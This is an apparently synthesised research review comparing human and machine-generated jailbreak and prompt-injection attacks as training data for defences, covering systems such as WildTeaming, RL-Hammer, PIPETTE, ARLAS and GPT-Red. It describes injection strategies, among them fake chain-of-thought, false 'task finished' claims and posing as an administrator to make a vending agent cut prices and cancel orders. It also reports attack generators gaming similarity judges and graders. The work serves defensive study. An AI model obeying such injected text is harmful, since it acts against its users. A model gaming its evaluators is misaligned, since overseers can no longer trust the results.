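Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model as the attacker, but didn't succeed. Automated attackers have improved greatly since then. OpenAI's GPT-Red, the kind of attacker they were trying to build, broke far more of a set of contest scenarios than people did. The experiments of 2021 and 2022 compared human attackers with generators that were weak even for their time, so they probably understate what synthetic attacks can do now.

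### Multiplying human attacks

Most practical systems combine the two sources, with people supplying the ideas and a model supplying the volume. Bartolo and colleagues built an early example, a question generator that preserved some of the benefit of human attacks but lost much of it. They trained one version of the generator on ordinary human-written questions and another on both ordinary and adversarial ones. Each version generated 87,598 questions, and the researchers trained a model on each set. On recorded questions that BERT had answered incorrectly, the model scored 32.3 with the first set and 44.1 with the second. A model trained directly on both kinds of human questions scored 65.3.

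In *WildTeaming at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) collected human attack strategies from records of real chatbot conversations in which users had tried to get round the safety training on their own initiative. The researchers found 16,854 harmful prompts that used some kind of trick, read about 200 of them and named 35 strategies. GPT-4 then marked the known strategies in the whole collection and proposed new ones. It found 105,438 uses of strategies, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters by the similarity of their descriptions.

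The same procedure found fewer strategies in machine-written attacks than in human-written ones. It found 162 clusters in 400 prompts from PAIR, a program in which one language model revises its attacks on another, and 510 in 666 jailbreak templates from the DAN collection, almost twice as many per prompt. The counts depend on how similar two descriptions must be to fall into one cluster. GPT-4 had also learned what to look for from human examples, which may have made it better at spotting human strategies than machine ones.

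To make new attacks, WildTeaming picks several strategies at random and asks a language model to rewrite a plain harmful request using them. Two filters then remove results that are off topic or harmless. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 79.9% of requests and PAIR on 78.6%, but WildTeaming's successes used 39 clusters of strategies and PAIR's used 29. Against Vicuna, a smaller open model, WildTeaming's successes used 55 clusters and PAIR's used 27. Human ideas added little to the chance of finding a working attack but much more to the variety of working attacks, which a defender's training depends on.

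Jiang and colleagues used the method to build a training set of 262,000 prompts with suitable responses. It has four kinds of prompt: plain harmful requests, harmful requests disguised by human strategies, harmless requests that resemble the plain harmful ones, and harmless requests in the same disguises. Ablations that removed parts of the set showed that every part was useful. Training on plain requests improved resistance to disguised ones, and vice versa, but the mixture protected best. Resistance kept improving as they added more of the set, with no loss of general ability. The strategies came from people, and machine generation added new combinations of them, a wide range of topics and the harmless look-alikes, which few people would think to write in large numbers.

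A single observed attack can be enough to generate many training examples. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assume in *Rapid Response* that some attacks will always get through. In their method, a developer watches for a new jailbreak, has a language model summarise its strategy and write about 1,000 similar attacks for other harmful requests, and trains a filter on the results. They tested this against six published attack programs, including one that hides the request in a cipher and another that leads up to it gradually over a long conversation.

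After one example of each attack strategy, the best filter cut the attack success rate (ASR) on new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. On altered versions that the filter hadn't seen, such as attacks using a different cipher, the ASR fell by a factor of more than 15. Another defence used the examples to write text-matching rules. With one example, it cut the ASR on familiar kinds of attack by a factor of more than 15, but it lost far more of its advantage on the altered versions than the filter did. Testing only on familiar kinds of attack would have made the text-matching rules look like a fairly good defence.

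In the ablations, the number of attacks generated from each example had a large effect on how well the defences worked. Using a more capable model to write the attacks substantially improved the best filter but didn't consistently help the other defences. In such a scheme, a person may need to do no more than notice one new attack, because the model generates the others from it.

Peng and colleagues aim to reduce the share of attempts that use uncovered strategies by covering each strategy soon after somebody uses it, rather than in advance. This assumes that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is plausible when the evidence is a harmful answer in a chat log. An injection that makes an agent leave one message out of a summary is much harder to notice. Their test is also weak evidence about human attackers, because the observed attacks and the test attacks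 came from the same six programs. The researchers chose in advance how to alter the attacks, whereas a person would keep changing an attack until it worked.

### From chatbots to agents

None of these six studies trained an agent. The defenders were reading-comprehension models, classifiers and chatbots, and the attacker always wrote to them directly. None had to finish a user's task while ignoring a prompt injection. Later work addresses some of these gaps. For example, He et al. train agents on attacks from different generators and compare the results.

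In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) consider harms that are more relevant to agents. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to attack other models towards any goal described in ordinary language, such as getting the target to write malware or leak data. Its ASR rose from about 34% to 85% on goals used in training, and from about 21% to 29% on new goals. They scored the two groups of goals differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. They also saw signs that long training overfitted the model to its training goals. Its successful attacks were slightly less varied than before training.

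So a generator can have its own transfer problem before any defender trains on its attacks. Padmakumar and colleagues leave to future work whether the attacks are useful for training defenders and how they compare with existing defensive datasets, including the one Jiang and colleagues built from human strategies. That comparison would help answer the question for chatbots, and a similar one using injections instead of jailbreaks would help answer it for agents.

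### Quantity, cost, labels and attackers

Comparisons of human and synthetic data depend on what is held equal. In the trial by Bartolo and colleagues, the model that people found hardest to fool was trained on 314,811 more questions than the model trained only on human data. None of the four models received that many extra human questions, so some of the improvement may come from the number of questions rather than who wrote them. With equal numbers, the result could easily go the other way. On recorded questions that had fooled BERT, a model trained on 87,598 unfiltered synthetic questions did about as well as one trained on 87,599 ordinary human questions. It did far worse than a model trained on the human set that included adversarial questions, although that set was a third larger.

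Comparing equal numbers of examples is the right way to find out which kind improves a model more, but a developer deciding which kind to buy needs a comparison at equal cost. At the trial's basic rate of 20 cents per question, another 314,811 human-written questions would have cost about $63,000, before bonuses and checking. The same number of successful injections would cost about $1.5 million at the prize money per success in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. With equal budgets, the synthetic set will therefore be much larger for agents than it was for reading comprehension, and its relative value depends on whether the additional attacks contain anything new.

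Label quality can matter more than the volume of synthetic data. Bartolo and colleagues tested models on recorded questions that RoBERTa had answered incorrectly. Training on 87,598 synthetic questions, with answers that people had chosen, gave a score of 28.8, and a later batch of 566,730 gave 32.8. When they had six models check the answers and filtered the batch to 380,785 questions, the score rose to 45.9. Cleaning the labels therefore added about three times as many points as a sixfold increase in volume, though the batches also differed in how the answers were chosen. Without the cleaning, a researcher would have concluded that synthetic questions were poor training data, when the problem was their answers. Ziegler and colleagues paid people to label every passage, including the paraphrases, so their synthetic data was cleaner than most but more expensive.

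Attack success is easier to label for agents, because a simulated environment can record whether the agent made the attacker's tool call and nobody has to judge the outcome. Deciding what the agent should have done instead is harder, especially when a web page contains some instructions that the user wanted it to follow.

The choice of test attackers alone can decide the result. Recorded human attacks favour a defender trained on attacks from the same people, as the replay scores in the reading trial suggest, and generated attacks favour a defender trained on the same generator's output. Live attackers partly avoid this bias, but they differ in skill, patience and pay. Each worker in the reading trial wrote between five and 50 questions, which gave them little chance to learn a model's weaknesses. Ziegler and colleagues' contractors worked for far longer but still tended to submit borderline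 cases when they faced the better classifiers. When the researchers used the same tool, they found more blatant failures, partly because they searched differently. The doubling in the time contractors needed may therefore be a poor guide to how long a more skilled attacker would need.

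## Experiments on the diversity of the attack generator

Attack generators trained with reinforcement learning often produce thousands of attacks based on a handful of strategies, so even a large set may contain little that is new. Researchers have tried several ways to make the attacks more varied, and a few have checked whether this helps the defender.

### Why a rewarded generator repeats itself

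The developer usually gives the generator a reward of 1 for an attack that succeeds and 0 for one that fails. So the tenth copy of a working attack gets the same reward as a new attack that works, and it is much easier to write.

Many developers also penalise the generator for drifting away from ordinary language, which preserves some variety. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, describe the ideal generator under such a penalty as

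p(x) ∝ p_ref(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Here p(x) is the probability that the generator writes attack x, p_ref(x) is the probability that the original model writes it, r(x) is the attack's average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write two attacks, one of which works 90% of the time and the other 80%. With β at 0.1, the ideal generator writes the better attack about 2.7 times as often as the other. With β at 0.01, it writes the better attack about 22,000 times as often.

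Developers who want strong attacks therefore have a reason to give up variety. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) built RL-Hammer, a generator that learns to write prompt injections from scratch. They found that even a β of 0.01 made the attacks noticeably weaker, so they removed the penalty. RL-Hammer then achieved an ASR of 98% against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5 on 100 test cases in a simple simulated environment.

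The usual training algorithm adds to the problem. The generator writes a group of attacks on one task, and the algorithm scores each attack by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose six of eight attacks use a familiar strategy and all succeed, while two try a new strategy and one succeeds. Each success scores 0.38 and the failure scores −2.65. Training then makes the generator less likely to use the new strategy, although it worked half the time and would have been more useful for training the defender. If all eight attacks succeed, every score is zero, so the scores don't change the generator's behavior.

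In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to draw harmful replies from Gemma-2b-it, a small chat model, with no reward for variety. The generator ended up writing almost the same prompt every time, so producing more attacks with it adds little. These prompts worked on Gemma 98.45% of the time and on one other chat model 90.81% of the time, but never on the other nine models tested.

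To encourage variety, a generator can be given a bonus for text that differs from what it has already written. Lee and colleagues tested a generator with this bonus. It found prompts that worked against a chat model without safety training, but they weren't very varied. It found no prompts that worked against Gemma and Llama-2, which had safety training.

### Rewards for different wording

Wen and colleagues had the opposite problem with prompt injections. Their generator's attacks still succeeded when they added a bonus for variety, but the attacks differed mostly in superficial ways. The researchers tried measuring the attacks' similarity by shared wording (BLEU), by words matched by meaning (BERTScore) and by embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They also asked a language model to judge how similar the attacks were. In the table, lower similarity means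 more variety.

| Bonus for low similarity in | BLEU similarity | Embedding similarity | Similarity judged by a language model | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 100% |
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 100% |
| BERTScore | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 98% |
| Embeddings | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Language model's judgement | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 98% |
| BLEU and embeddings | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 97% |

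The generator did well on every diversity measure that earned it a bonus, and its attacks succeeded almost as often as before. But when Wen and colleagues read the attacks, they found that they still used the same strategy. The generator changed capital letters and swapped words to lower its BLEU score, and put an irrelevant question in front of the usual injection to change the embedding. It also easily satisfied the language model judge, whose similarity score fell from 0.96 to zero while embedding similarity stayed the same as without a bonus.

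Without a bonus, RL-Hammer often settled on a fixed opening and closing that it could wrap around any attacker's task. Wen and colleagues point out that an attacker could then reuse that text without the generator. But the strategy varied between training runs, with one run producing polite injections and another stern commands. Pooling attacks from several runs might therefore be a simple way to increase coverage, though Wen and colleagues didn't train a defender, so they didn't test whether this would help.

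PISmith, a later generator, encourages variety in single tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. According to He and colleagues, training gives the generator a bonus for keeping its choice of the next token uncertain, but the bonus shrinks once enough attacks succeed. The pressure to explore therefore weakens once the generator has found a strategy it can repeat.

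### A dictionary of strategies

He and colleagues designed PIPETTE, which trains both a generator and a defender, to reward new strategies instead of new wording. They adapted the method from *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), which used it to separate jailbreaks into recurring strategies. They cite that work and the study by Lee and colleagues as evidence that resistance to unseen jailbreaks depends on the variety of the training attacks as well as their number.

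PIPETTE builds a dictionary of strategies from the injections that have worked so far.

1. A small language model reads each injection and lists the strategies in it. For each one, it writes a name, copies the relevant words and explains how they divert the agent, leaving out details of the particular task.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a list of numbers.
3. An algorithm searches for 32 basic patterns, so that it can approximate every explanation by mixing a few of them.
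4. A language model reads the explanations that best match each pattern and gives the pattern a name and description. The system then merges near-duplicates.

In the third step, the algorithm minimises

½‖X − DΓ‖² + α‖Γ‖₁

where X holds the explanations, D the 32 patterns and Γ the amount of each pattern in each explanation. The first term measures the error of the approximation. The second discourages the algorithm from using many patterns at once, and α sets the balance between the two. Mixing is useful because one injection can combine several strategies. One pattern that He and colleagues describe consists of claiming that the user's task is finished and then giving new orders. Another consists of presenting the attacker's task as a routine item in the agent's workflow.

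The explainability score measures how well the dictionary accounts for a new injection, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The system finds the five patterns that best match the injection's explanation and gives them to a second language model, the grader. The grader lists the components of the new strategy, gives critical components a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 1, and calculates the share of the total weight that the known patterns cover. It converts that share to a mark from 1 to 5, then subtracts one point if any critical component is missing, with a minimum mark of 1.

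For example, an injection might have two critical components and one minor one, for a total weight of five. If the dictionary covers everything except the minor component, the share is 80%, the mark is 3 and the score is 0.5 on an even scale. If it misses a critical component instead, the share is 60%, the mark drops from 2 to 1 and the score is zero. A strategy can therefore count as fully new even when the dictionary covers more than half of it.

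PIPETTE's generator receives a coverage reward for each injection:

r_cov = success × (1 − score)

A successful injection that repeats a known strategy has a score near 1 and earns almost nothing extra, while one that uses a new strategy earns close to the full reward. Multiplying by success, which is 1 or 0, prevents the generator from earning the reward with strange text that doesn't work.

The generator still receives the ordinary reward for success, weighted twice as heavily as the coverage reward. The algorithm compares each kind of reward separately across a group of six injections on the same task. If all six succeed, they all get the same ordinary reward, but the newest strategy gets the highest coverage reward, so the generator still has an incentive to change.

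The system rebuilds the dictionary every 25 training steps, keeping the old entries and adding explanations from new injections that scored below 0.5. If the dictionary never changed, the generator could find one new strategy and collect the reward for it indefinitely. The generator could also return to an old strategy that was no longer in the dictionary if each rebuild used only the latest injections.

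### What the defenders gained

He et al. ran RL-Hammer, PISmith and PIPETTE's generator for 250 steps each on the same 560 task pairs. They used the successful injections to train two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, by either reinforcement learning or imitation.

They then tested every defender on 40 task pairs from another benchmark with three unfamiliar attacks. ChatInject is a fixed attack that imitates chat formatting. TAP and a genetic search each use a language model to revise an injection up to about 250 times, guided by the agent's behaviour. ASR here is the share of task pairs on which an attack succeeded at least once, and the worst ASR in the table is the highest of the three rates.

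| Defender | Source of training attacks | Training pairs broken | Injections collected | Worst ASR after reinforcement learning | Worst ASR after imitation | Benign utility after reinforcement learning | Benign utility after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% | 54.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% | 60.8% | 53.6% |
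| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% | 59.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% | 25.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 41.07% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 35.1% | 29.9% |

PISmith's attacks succeeded on twice as many of Qwen's training pairs as RL-Hammer's did. Yet after reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks, Qwen failed on 47.5% of the test pairs, compared with 27.5% after reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's. Training on PISmith's attacks also produced the weaker defender in both Llama settings, and produced the stronger one only when Qwen learned by imitation.

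Defenders trained on PIPETTE's attacks had the lowest worst ASR in all four settings. They also had the highest benign utility in three settings and came within about a point of the highest in the fourth, so they didn't lower ASR by failing at ordinary tasks. Before training, Qwen completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks and Llama 40.2%. Imitation gave a lower ASR than reinforcement learning with every set of attacks, but always with a loss of utility. For Llama with RL-Hammer's attacks, the loss was so large that the 15.0% ASR is weak evidence that the model had learned to resist injections.

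To find out whether coverage accounted for the differences, He and colleagues also built a dictionary for each generator from all the injections it had found by a given point in training. They then measured how well the dictionary explained ChatInject's attacks, which none of the generators had seen. On Qwen, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20, while PIPETTE's eventually reached about 0.60. On Llama, the figures were 0.35 and 0.77. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after the first two measurements, even though the generator kept finding successful injections.

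The fall in PISmith's score shows a weakness in the measure. A strategy that the generator has found stays in its collection, so true coverage can't go down. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies may fill the dictionary, which holds only 32 patterns. If so, the score underestimates the coverage of a repetitive generator. A rare but useful strategy could be in the training data but missing from the dictionary, and the defender might still learn from it, although probably less well than from a strategy with many examples.

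### Keeping the agent useful

He and colleagues also changed how the defender learns from PIPETTE's attacks. Before acting, the agent writes down whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned tool call serves the user's task. A language model grades these checks during training.

A further reward applies to individual tokens. During training the developer knows exactly which text is the injection. The developer can therefore calculate how likely the agent would have been to write each token after an instruction to ignore the injection, and how likely after an instruction to obey it:

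r_token = log [ p(token | ignore the injection) / p(token | obey the injection) ]

A token that is more likely in the first case gets a positive reward. Rewarding each token gives more precise feedback than a single score for the whole task.

With both additions, benign utility rose to 65.0% for Qwen and 41.2% for Llama, slightly above the untrained models. In an ablation on Qwen, reinforcement learning on PIPETTE's attacks with only the ordinary reward cut ChatInject's ASR from 46.2% to 3.6%, and the additions lowered it to 1.4%. The additions had a larger effect on the share of user tasks that the agent finished under attack, which rose from 31.9% before training to 45.5% with the ordinary reward and 58.1% with the additions.

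The full system also did well against the genetic search, the stronger of the two adaptive attacks. In the table, Meta SecAlign and SecOPD are defences that others had trained into the same models.

| Model | ASR with no added defence | ASR with another trained defence | ASR with PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
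| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | None tested | 10.0% |

This is good evidence that synthetic data can protect an agent against automated attacks that are new to it. It is weaker evidence that diversity helps, because PIPETTE differs from the other defences in both its training attacks and its training method. The earlier comparison is the better test of diversity because it held the training method constant.

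### How much 40 task pairs can show

After reinforcement learning, Qwen lost 19 of the 40 test pairs with PISmith's attacks as training data and 11 with RL-Hammer's, a difference of 20 percentage points. If the results were independent, the 95% confidence interval for this difference would run from about −1 to 41 points, which just includes zero.

Both defenders faced the same pairs, and some pairs are probably easier to attack than others, so the results are not independent. The right test is therefore a paired one such as McNemar's, which ignores the pairs on which both defenders had the same outcome and checks whether the remaining pairs split more unevenly than chance would explain. The PISmith-trained defender lost eight more of the remaining pairs than the RL-Hammer-trained one did, but the number of remaining pairs can't be worked out from the totals.

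| Pairs lost only by the PISmith-trained defender | Pairs lost only by the RL-Hammer-trained defender | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 12 | 4 | 7.7% |
| 19 | 11 | 20% |

The difference is significant at the 5% level only if the RL-Hammer-trained defender lost at most two pairs that the PISmith-trained defender didn't. In the other three settings, the defenders differed by one or two pairs, once in PISmith's favour. If each setting were equally likely to favour either defender, the PISmith-trained defender would do worse in at least three of the four about 31% of the time. Most of the evidence against PISmith therefore comes from one training run on one model.

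Wen and colleagues found that RL-Hammer settles on different strategies in different runs, so the quality of its training data depends partly on luck, and another run could well give a different answer. Testing more task pairs would narrow the confidence interval for these defenders, but finding out whether one generator usually produces better data than the other requires repeated runs.

He et al. cautiously conclude that a high ASR in training doesn't guarantee a robust defender, and their results support this. The results don't establish that more successful generators tend to produce worse training data, since PIPETTE broke the most training pairs on both models and also produced the best defenders.

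PIPETTE's advantage is more consistent. In every setting, its defenders lost three to six fewer pairs than the better of the two rivals. But the coverage reward wasn't the only difference between the generators. PIPETTE also supplied 16% more injections than PISmith for Qwen and 18% more for Llama, though PISmith's results make it doubtful that the extra injections alone explain the gap.

The way the generators sampled tasks could matter more. PIPETTE attacked 12 task pairs at each step, while the other two attacked four. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE therefore attacked each of the 560 training pairs more than five times on average, and the others attacked each fewer than twice. Training on more tasks may itself produce more varied attacks. A fair test would retrain PIPETTE's generator with the same sampling but no coverage reward. The ablation doesn't test this, because it removes parts of the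 defender's training and leaves the generator unchanged.

He and colleagues haven't compared the grader's marks with human judgements, so its reliability is also uncertain. RL-Hammer's attacks easily satisfied a language model that judged similarity, and PIPETTE's generator might have made old strategies look new to the grader. That would have raised the generator's coverage reward, but it shouldn't have made the defenders more robust. The lower ASRs therefore suggest that at least some of the strategies were actually new.

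The largest gap in the tests, for human attackers, is that no person attacked any of the defenders. ChatInject is a template, and the other two attacks come from automated searches that used a language model with only four billion parameters. He and colleagues also selected test pairs on which fixed attacks had already beaten the untrained Qwen, so the pairs are unusually vulnerable. The two benchmarks have different tasks but share some tools, and some of the attacker's goals are similar, so part of the test was familiar to the defenders.

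PIPETTE may cover many strategies that machines use and still miss the ones that people prefer. A developer could investigate this inexpensively by using the explainability score to compare how well each generator's dictionary explains recorded human injections. The scores would give a rough estimate of the share of human attacks that use uncovered strategies, though the grader's mistakes would affect that estimate.

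### Other ways to find varied attacks

Lee and colleagues changed the generator's objective so that it would write each attack in proportion to its reward, instead of concentrating on the best one. They used a method called a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which minimises

( log [ Z × p(x) / R(x) ] )²

where p(x) is the probability of writing prompt x, R(x) is its reward and Z is a constant that the method learns. The reward combines how harmful the target's reply is with how natural the prompt sounds. The loss is zero only when p(x) equals R(x)/Z, so writing a good prompt too often is as much an error as writing it too rarely.

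On its own, this method found few working prompts against models with safety training. Lee and colleagues therefore collected every good prompt it found and trained a fresh copy of the generator to imitate them all equally. This generator's prompts worked on Gemma 85.16% of the time. The share that also worked on ten other models ranged from 23% to 77%, depending on the model.

The researchers measured diversity as the average distance between the prompts' embeddings. RL-Hammer increased a similar measure by adding irrelevant questions, but this generator received no reward for embedding distance, so its prompts were less likely to differ in such irrelevant ways.

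Lee and colleagues then trained six copies of Gemma to refuse harmful requests, each on 1,024 prompts from a different method. The copy trained on the varied prompts was the most resistant to the other reinforcement-learning generators, and its general abilities hardly changed. The other five copies remained vulnerable to the varied prompts. The comparison was fairly easy to win, since one of the other generators had written almost the same prompt 1,024 times and another had found no prompt that worked.

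Yun and colleagues observed that even GFlowNets tend to stay with topics where attacks succeed easily, such as finding out where somebody lives. Their method, Active Attacks, makes those topics less rewarding. After each round of attacks, the researchers train the target to refuse everything the generator has found. They then reset the generator to its original state and start again, so that it has to look for other weaknesses. They train the final defender on the attacks from all rounds so that it doesn't forget the early ones.

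The Active Attacks paper measures diversity by the category of harm in each prompt, such as privacy or violent crime. Four small chat models withstood 39.59% of the test attacks on average before training, 91.00% after training on ordinary GFlowNet attacks and 99.71% after training on Active Attacks. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against defenders trained on ordinary GFlowNet prompts, while ordinary GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against defenders trained on Active Attacks. Active Attacks took only 6% more computing time than the ordinary GFlowNet method.

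These large improvements may not carry over to agents. A category of harm is what the attacker wants, whereas an attack strategy is how the attacker tries to get it, so a generator could cover every category with one strategy. With prompt injections, the developer already chooses the attacker's tasks and can vary them directly, but lacks a variety of ways to make the agent carry them out. Both teams also tested their defenders against automated generators like those that supplied the training attacks, not against people.

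### Training against a history of attackers

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to agents that use web pages. Its method, ARLAS, trains a generator and an agent together. The generator adds injections to the pages and earns a reward if the agent reveals private information about its user. The agent earns a reward if it finishes the task without revealing any.

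Training the agent and the attack generator together can produce a cycle. The agent learns to resist one strategy, the generator switches to another, and the agent forgets how to resist the first while learning to resist the second. To prevent this, the researchers save copies of the generator throughout training and train the agent against all of them. The generator always attacks the newest version of the agent, so it gains nothing from strategies that would have worked only on earlier versions.

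Wang and colleagues measured diversity as the average embedding distance between all the injections up to a given point in training, and found that it rose steadily. On new tasks in the training environment, the ARLAS agent was the safest of those they compared, whichever generator attacked it. But the gains almost disappeared on AgentDojo, where both the tasks and the attacks were new.

| Training method for Gemma3 12B | ASR on AgentDojo | Tasks completed |
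|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| ARLAS without the saved generators | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| SPAG | 5.4% | 26.2% |
| Prompted generator that doesn't learn | 6.5% | 25.7% |

Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to training the agent against many versions of the generator, and the improvement did disappear when they removed the saved versions. But they also adapted SPAG, a method that trains language models through games, to web agents. The agent trained with SPAG had the same ASR as the one trained with ARLAS, even though SPAG kept no earlier generators. On a second model, Qwen3 14B, ARLAS lowered the ASR only from 1.6% to 1.4%. Both models were already hard to attack on this test, which left little room for improvement.

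ARLAS also learned from a narrower range of attacks than PIPETTE did. Its generator had only one goal, stealing private information, and was not rewarded for using new strategies. The rise in embedding distance may therefore partly reflect new wording rather than new strategies.

PIPETTE has a different limitation, because it runs only one round. Its generator attacks the untrained agent, and the defender learns from the results. This can't expose weaknesses that the training itself creates. He and colleagues leave further rounds to future work, partly because a new generator might succeed too rarely against the trained agent to learn anything.

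RL-Hammer's training suggests a way round this. An attacker trained only against a weak model had an ASR of about zero against GPT-4o, and one trained only against well-defended models almost never succeeded, so it had little to learn from. Wen and colleagues trained the generator against a weak and a strong model at the same time, with partial credit for breaking either. Strategies it discovered on the weak model helped it begin to succeed against the strong one, and its ASR against GPT-4o reached 98%. OpenAI likewise trains GPT-Red against many defenders. In a second round of PIPETTE, the untrained agent could serve as the weak model and the trained agent as the strong one.

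## Developers' reports from production models

GPT-Red is the largest published attempt to protect production models with synthetic attacks. OpenAI built it from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it by self-play, in which an attacker and several defenders improve by competing with each other. To create realistic scenarios, Wallace and colleagues took tasks OpenAI already used to train its models, such as searching the web, reading email and editing code. They let the attacker rewrite a small part of what the defender would read.

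### Self-play step by step

Each round of training runs as follows.

1. The training program picks a task, a defender and a place for the attack, such as the body of an email that the defender will open. It also gives the attacker a goal, for instance to make the defender send a secret key to an outside website.
2. The attacker drafts an injection and tries it on the defender. It gets back a record of what the defender did, often with the probability of each token the defender wrote, and feedback from language models that judge the result. It can then revise the draft and try again.
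3. When the attacker is satisfied or runs out of time, it submits one final attack.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack is valid. An attacker that changes something a real adversary couldn't control gets a reward of zero.
5. The training program inserts the final attack and lets the defender continue from that point. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
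6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The drafts in the second step make a large difference to the attacker's success. Wallace and colleagues gave an untrained attacker a fixed number of queries to the defender. The attacker succeeded more often when it used the queries to revise one attack than when it made separate attempts, and the advantage of revising grew with the number of queries.

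The checks in the fourth step don't catch everything. In one example, the developer's instructions banned Unicode symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the grading program would count as a violation. Training on attacks like this may teach a defender to satisfy the grader without helping it resist a criminal's deception.

During training, the attacker's success rate rose with each new strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it. Crude attempts to override the developer's instructions appeared early. Fake chain-of-thought attacks came later, in which the injected text imitates the private reasoning that the defender writes before it acts, so the defender treats the attacker's plan as its own. Academic researchers independently discovered the same strategy at about the same time, so people can find at least some of the attacks that GPT-Red finds.

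Early versions of self-play used only one defender. The attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, as RL-Hammer did, because any strategy that beat that defender kept earning the full reward. Wallace and colleagues reduced the problem by training the attacker against many defenders, including some highly resistant to different kinds of attack. No single strategy beats them all, so the attacker has to use its queries to find each defender's weakness.

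Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many of the attacks didn't transfer, so the attacker must have been tailoring them. This is weaker evidence that it used many strategies, because it could have tailored the wording of a few strategies to each model's quirks. Wallace and colleagues also read the attacks and found them diverse, but they don't count the strategies or compare them with the ones people use, so it is unclear how many human strategies GPT-Red covers.

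### Trained attackers and frozen ones

In a controlled experiment on a smaller GPT-5 model, Wallace and colleagues compared three sources of training attacks: a frozen language model prompted to write attacks, a frozen model that could also query the defender and revise its attacks, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained with self-play became robust fastest and ended up the most robust.

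This is good evidence that a learning attacker supplies better training data than a fixed one, at least for resisting machine-written attacks. The score was an average over benchmarks of direct prompt injections. Of the six benchmarks that Wallace and colleagues describe, five consist of machine-written attacks, mostly from trained attackers, so the test favoured the defender that had been trained against a learning attacker. The sixth, TensorTrust, contains attacks that people wrote in an online game, and a separate score for it would have been more informative about human attackers.

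### GPT-Red against people and a vending machine

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the 2025 indirect prompt injection contest, using GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red led 84% to 13%, even though it had not trained on these scenarios or their goals.

Much of this lead may come from feedback. When GPT-5.5 wrote a single attack without querying the defender, it did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could query the defender, but still not as well as GPT-Red. GPT-Red's tool can also return token probabilities, which outside attackers rarely see. OpenAI says the attacker it trained for the Atlas browser had a similar advantage because it could read the defender's hidden reasoning.

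The number of attempts behind the human figure is unclear, so 13% may not be the most that people could achieve. The contest also fixed the scenarios and goals in advance. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. Andon Labs built the agent and gave it control over prices, stock and orders. GPT-Red practised in a simulation, then attacked the live agent by pretending to be a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order an item worth more than $100 and offer that for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The test is good evidence that GPT-Red works on real systems outside its training, but it doesn't show whether the attacks are useful as training data, because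 nobody trained the vending agent on them.

### What GPT-5.6 resisted

OpenAI added GPT-Red's attacks to the reinforcement learning that produced GPT-5.6. To make the tests harder than the training, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each attack worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld from training one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding.

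| Test of GPT-5.6 | Who wrote the attacks | Replay or live | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, withheld datasets and coding tasks | Automated attackers | Replay | Resisted more than 50%, and up to 89% |
| Contest scenarios | GPT-Red, with queries to the defender | Live | ASR below 4% per attempt |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | A trained attacker that specialised in them | Replay | Resisted 95.9%, against 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
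| Attacks from the 2025 contest | People | Replay | Resisted 100%, after correction of one grading error |

The withheld sets are a serious test of whether robustness carries over to new tasks. Resistance on them was between 50% and 89%, far below GPT-5.6's almost perfect record against GPT-Red's direct injections. Some of the gap comes from noisy grading, which prevents any model from reaching 100% on some tests, and the attacks were unusually strong. But machine-written attacks still worked fairly often when both the attack and the setting were unfamiliar.

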